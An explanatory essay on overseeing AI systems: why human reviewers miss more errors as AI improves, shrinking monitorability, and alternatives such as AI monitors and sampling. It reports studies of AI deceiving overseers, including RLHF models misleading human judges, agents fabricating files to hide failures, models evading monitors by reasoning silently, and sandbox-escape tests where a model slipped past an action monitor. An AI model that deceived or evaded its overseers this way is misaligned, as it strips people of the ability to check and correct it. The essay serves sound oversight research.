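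### Overseers who make a reliable AI worse

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a different problem with accurate systems. Drawing on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues about highly reliable decision aids, it examines why people who work with an AI more accurate than themselves so often do worse than the AI alone. In one lung cancer study, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI 80%, so radiologists had many chances to overrule a correct answer.

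The article suggests three reasons: people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate how accurate the AI is, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's. The last is doubtful as a general rule, since Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot persuaded people more often than a human adviser did.

Underestimating the AI can do a lot of damage by itself. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 scans, and a radiologist with a d' of 2 flips the labels she thinks are wrong. She overrules it as often as would be sensible if it were right 90% of the time:

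| AI's real accuracy | Wrong labels from the AI alone | Wrong labels after her review | Wrong labels if she knew its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 99% | 10 | 23 | 9.5 |

Her skill and habits are the same in both rows, but she removes 30 errors with the old AI and adds 13 with the new one. Even if she knew exactly how accurate the new AI was, her review would remove only about one error in every 2,000 scans. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, conclude more generally that a person and an aid together often do little better than the better of the two alone, and can do much worse if the person gives the aid the wrong weight.

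The table assumes that her evidence is independent of the AI's, but she and the AI are looking at the same scan. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who overlooks this overlap. In the model, there is always a level of AI capability above which the AI does better alone than with the person's help. If the overlap is severe, that level is no higher than the person's own ability, so the two together never do better than the better of them would alone. These results come from a model and depend on the person's mistake, since someone who weighed the evidence correctly wouldn't make a good AI worse.

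The radiologist could still be worth keeping in case the AI fails. If a faulty update cut the AI's accuracy to 60%, the same habits would remove about 174 errors per 1,000 scans. Her review would be worthwhile overall if the AI were broken more than about 7% of the time. That threshold would be lower if the AI's failures were especially harmful.

In-Mind rejects removing people from decisions, partly because that would give up any chance of people and AI doing better together. It proposes instead that the AI state its confidence as low, medium or high, explain which kinds of cases it handles badly, and pass on cases where a particular person is likely to do better. This depends on the AI being able to identify when it is likely to be wrong, and Shi and colleagues found that one model's stated confidence was a weak guide to whether it was right.

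### How the errors change

As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people searching for something tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The evidence for this low-prevalence effect comes mostly from baggage screening and similar searches, so applying it to AI oversight is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe, because approving is usually correct in any yes-or-no judgement where errors are rare.

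Even if an agent makes fewer errors per step, more of its tasks can contain an error if the tasks get longer. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1% per step, and its owner therefore gives it tasks of 100 steps instead of 10. The chance of at least one error in a task rises from 40% to 63%.

The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 reports. Forty are glaring, and the radiologist catches 95% of those. Ten are subtle, and she catches 20%. Her overall catch rate is 80%. A new version leaves only 4 glaring errors and 6 subtle ones, and her catch rate drops to 50% although she is reading exactly as well as before. (She also misses only 5 errors instead of 10, so a falling catch rate doesn't always mean that the outcome is worse.)

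Developers plausibly remove the obvious errors first, but the case for this rests mostly on reasoning rather than data. There is some direct evidence that AI systems make errors on problems that people also find hard. In Shi and colleagues' study, even committees working without AI help did much worse on the items that the model got wrong. The comparison used only one model, though, so we can't tell from it whether the errors that remain in better models are harder for people to catch.

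An AI that becomes cheaper and more useful will also produce more, so the total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. How fast output will grow compared with accuracy is an empirical question, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that people already review only a tiny share of what AI agents do.

Errors can also become more persuasive. Many developers train models on human feedback, which means people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this training directly, although the experiment is now old. People had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. The training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The share of wrong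 answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

Mitchell and colleagues cite later research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. They also cite later work on "upward deception", in which agents that couldn't complete a task hid the failure, for example by fabricating a file. Both findings make it more likely that overseers will accept bad work, but the studies didn't measure how far the catch rate falls.

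### Adding up the missed errors

The number of errors that get past an overseer is:

missed errors = outputs × error prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 5% are wrong. If its overseer catches 80% of the errors, she misses 10. A later version produces 20,000 outputs and only 1% are wrong, but she now catches only 30% of the errors. She misses 140, even though the AI's error rate is a fifth of what it was.

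There are 20 times as many outputs and a fifth as many errors in each thousand, so the total number of errors is four times as high. The share she misses rises from 20% to 70%, or 3.5 times. Multiplying 4 by 3.5 gives 14 times as many missed errors. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Outputs | Error prevalence | Catch rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
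| 20,000 | 1% | 80% | 40 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 70% | 60 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 30% | 140 |
| 20,000 | 0.05% | 0% | 10 |

Lack of time could cut the reviewer's catch rate to 30%. If she used to spend three minutes on each of 1,000 outputs, she would now have nine seconds for each of 20,000 in the same 50 hours. Rarity alone probably wouldn't lower the rate that far, since Wolfe's baggage searchers still found 70% of targets when only 1% of bags contained one.

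To keep the total at 10, she would have to catch 95% of the errors. With a d' of 2.12, she could do this only by objecting so readily that she also rejected about 6,300 sound outputs.

Whether 140 missed errors is worse than 10 depends on what the extra 19,000 reports replaced. An individual patient is a little safer, because the share of reports with a missed error has fallen from 1% to 0.7%. If people used to write those extra reports and got 3% of them wrong, the change has prevented hundreds of errors. If nobody wrote them before, the errors in them are new.

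The calculation also treats all errors alike. Suppose each missed error in a letter costs €100, so 140 of them cost €14,000. The organisation then trusts the AI enough to let it also make payments, and one missed error in 100 now costs €100,000. The same number of errors would cost about €154,000, nearly all of it from one or two errors. The claim that organisations give better systems more dangerous work rests on an argument about incentives, and the size of the effect will vary a great deal between organisations.

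### Less evidence to inspect

Overseers can judge an AI agent only by what they can observe, and the amount they can observe may be shrinking. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to examine what oversight relies on today. One important source of information is the chain of thought, the text that many models write as they work through a problem. Others include the agent's actions and its internal computations.

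The report concludes that these sources are likely to become less informative unless developers intervene. For example, a future model might reason internally instead of in text, or recognise a safety test and behave better during it. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, counts more than 20 ways this could happen, and says that existing methods largely work well on today's systems. Taylor, giving a personal view, calls current oversight "not great, not terrible". Experts disagreed about whether models will move away from written reasoning, and about whether watching an agent's actions would be enough to prevent harm if they did.

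The May report was mostly a forecast. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) followed it with measurements from AISI's pre-release tests of new models. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. An overseer who relies on reading a model's reasoning would have no written reasoning to check for those problems.

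In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can do) while an AI monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The newest model tested scored 32%, so the rate did not rise with every new model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

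These measurements are direct evidence about AI monitors but indirect evidence about human overseers, since a person might notice things the monitor missed or miss things it caught. But a person who sees only a list of actions is missing the same information the monitor was missing, and she has less time to read the list.

### Agents that wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build agents makes oversight harder. An agent's user must approve its actions, follow its plan and foresee what might go wrong, in addition to doing her own work. The interface presents information in the order the agent produces it, which is rarely the order in which a person needs it to make a judgement. In one study they cite, experienced programmers coped by assuming that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

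Training on human approval could create a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well. The developer records the approval as a success and uses it in training. The next version writes plans that are smoother and easier to skim, so overseers check them less closely and approve more of them. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the developer treats approval as proof of good work.

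Mitchell and colleagues argue that the loop could occur. Each link has some support, including the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but this doesn't show that the whole loop occurs in a product. Mitchell and colleagues' broader claim, that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires, relies partly on research into deskilling, where the results are mixed.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the agent's plan is still unfolding. Adapting would also take feedback, which overseers often lack.

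Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper accepts this in part, and recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before it asks for review, so that the user can judge related changes together. But better logs don't help someone who has been approving requests for six hours, so the paper also proposes organisational measures, such as breaks and removing targets for the volume of work. It also suggests comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of what it did, and checking whether its writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as users tire.

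A developer can also address the feedback loop fairly directly by independently measuring how well reviewers were checking before it trains on their approvals. If a reviewer has just approved three planted errors, the developer should give little weight to her other approvals that day.

### Alternatives to checking every output

The simplest reply to these worries is that a good enough AI doesn't need much correction. In the last row of the table of missed errors, nobody reviews anything, yet only 10 errors are missed because the AI is 100 times as accurate as the original AI. Mitchell and colleagues object that this reliability is still an assumption about future systems, and that an agent flexible enough to serve many users will sometimes fail them.

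Even if an AI system is very accurate, somebody has to establish that. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.05% of its outputs are wrong, a hospital would have to check about 6,000 outputs and find no errors. At 20 minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours of expert work, and the hospital would have to start again if a new version behaved differently. The checkers would also have to be good enough to notice errors, or finding none would be very little evidence that the system is accurate.

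Programs can replace human checkers where an exact rule defines what counts as correct. A proof checker, for example, tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before. Its accuracy doesn't drop as it checks more proofs, and a fluently written argument is no more likely to pass.

People still have to decide what to prove. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of patients by age, and a checker proves that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list counts as sorted. The programmer should also have required the output to contain every patient. This kind of mistake is particularly dangerous because the proof is sound even though the program is useless.

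Software can't check most of a radiologist's work against a rule. It can check that a report names the right patient and doesn't confuse left and right, but it can't prove that a shadow is harmless. Using software for the checks it can do would still give the radiologist more time to assess shadows.

AI reviewers can check outputs that no exact rule covers. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor's alarm can trigger either an automatic safeguard or human review.

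Suppose an AI reviewer screens the 20,000 outputs, 200 of which are wrong. It flags 90% of the errors and 1% of the sound outputs, so a person has 378 cases to examine. Nearly half of them are real errors, and spending three minutes on each case takes her about 19 hours. If she catches 80% of the errors she sees, 56 of the 200 errors get through, compared with 140 when she skimmed everything.

But if the AI reviewer flags only half of the errors, 120 get through, and she can't tell that from her queue. This could easily happen if the reviewer has the same blind spots as the model it is checking, because it is a copy of that model or was trained on similar data. AISI's sandbox results suggest that a monitor can also fall behind as agents improve. So people still have to set the threshold for an alarm, judge the flagged cases, and plant known errors among all the outputs to see what the AI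 reviewer misses.

People can also examine samples, rules and trends instead of judging single outputs, which is roughly what Gaube and colleagues mean by systemic oversight. Suppose a hospital carefully checks a random 300 of its 20,000 reports each week. If 1% of reports are wrong, it should find about three errors. If it investigates whenever it finds seven or more, it will raise a false alarm about once every 30 weeks. If the error rate triples, it will have about a 79% chance of noticing in the first week.

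Checking the sample takes 15 hours a week at three minutes a report, and it makes better use of a rested expert's strengths than skimming does. It also requires different abilities, because somebody has to choose what to measure, know enough statistics to tell a real change from chance, and look separately at groups of patients whose results an average could hide. The expert still needs to read scans well, because the results depend on how accurately she checks the sample.

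Sampling leaves most errors uncorrected. In an ordinary week, the hospital would find three wrong reports and leave about 197 in patients' records unless something else caught them. That may be acceptable for outputs that are easy to correct later, but an action that could do serious and permanent harm needs a rule that stops it beforehand. A hospital could let an agent reschedule appointments and have staff check a sample each week, but use software to block the agent from deleting patient records until a person approves.
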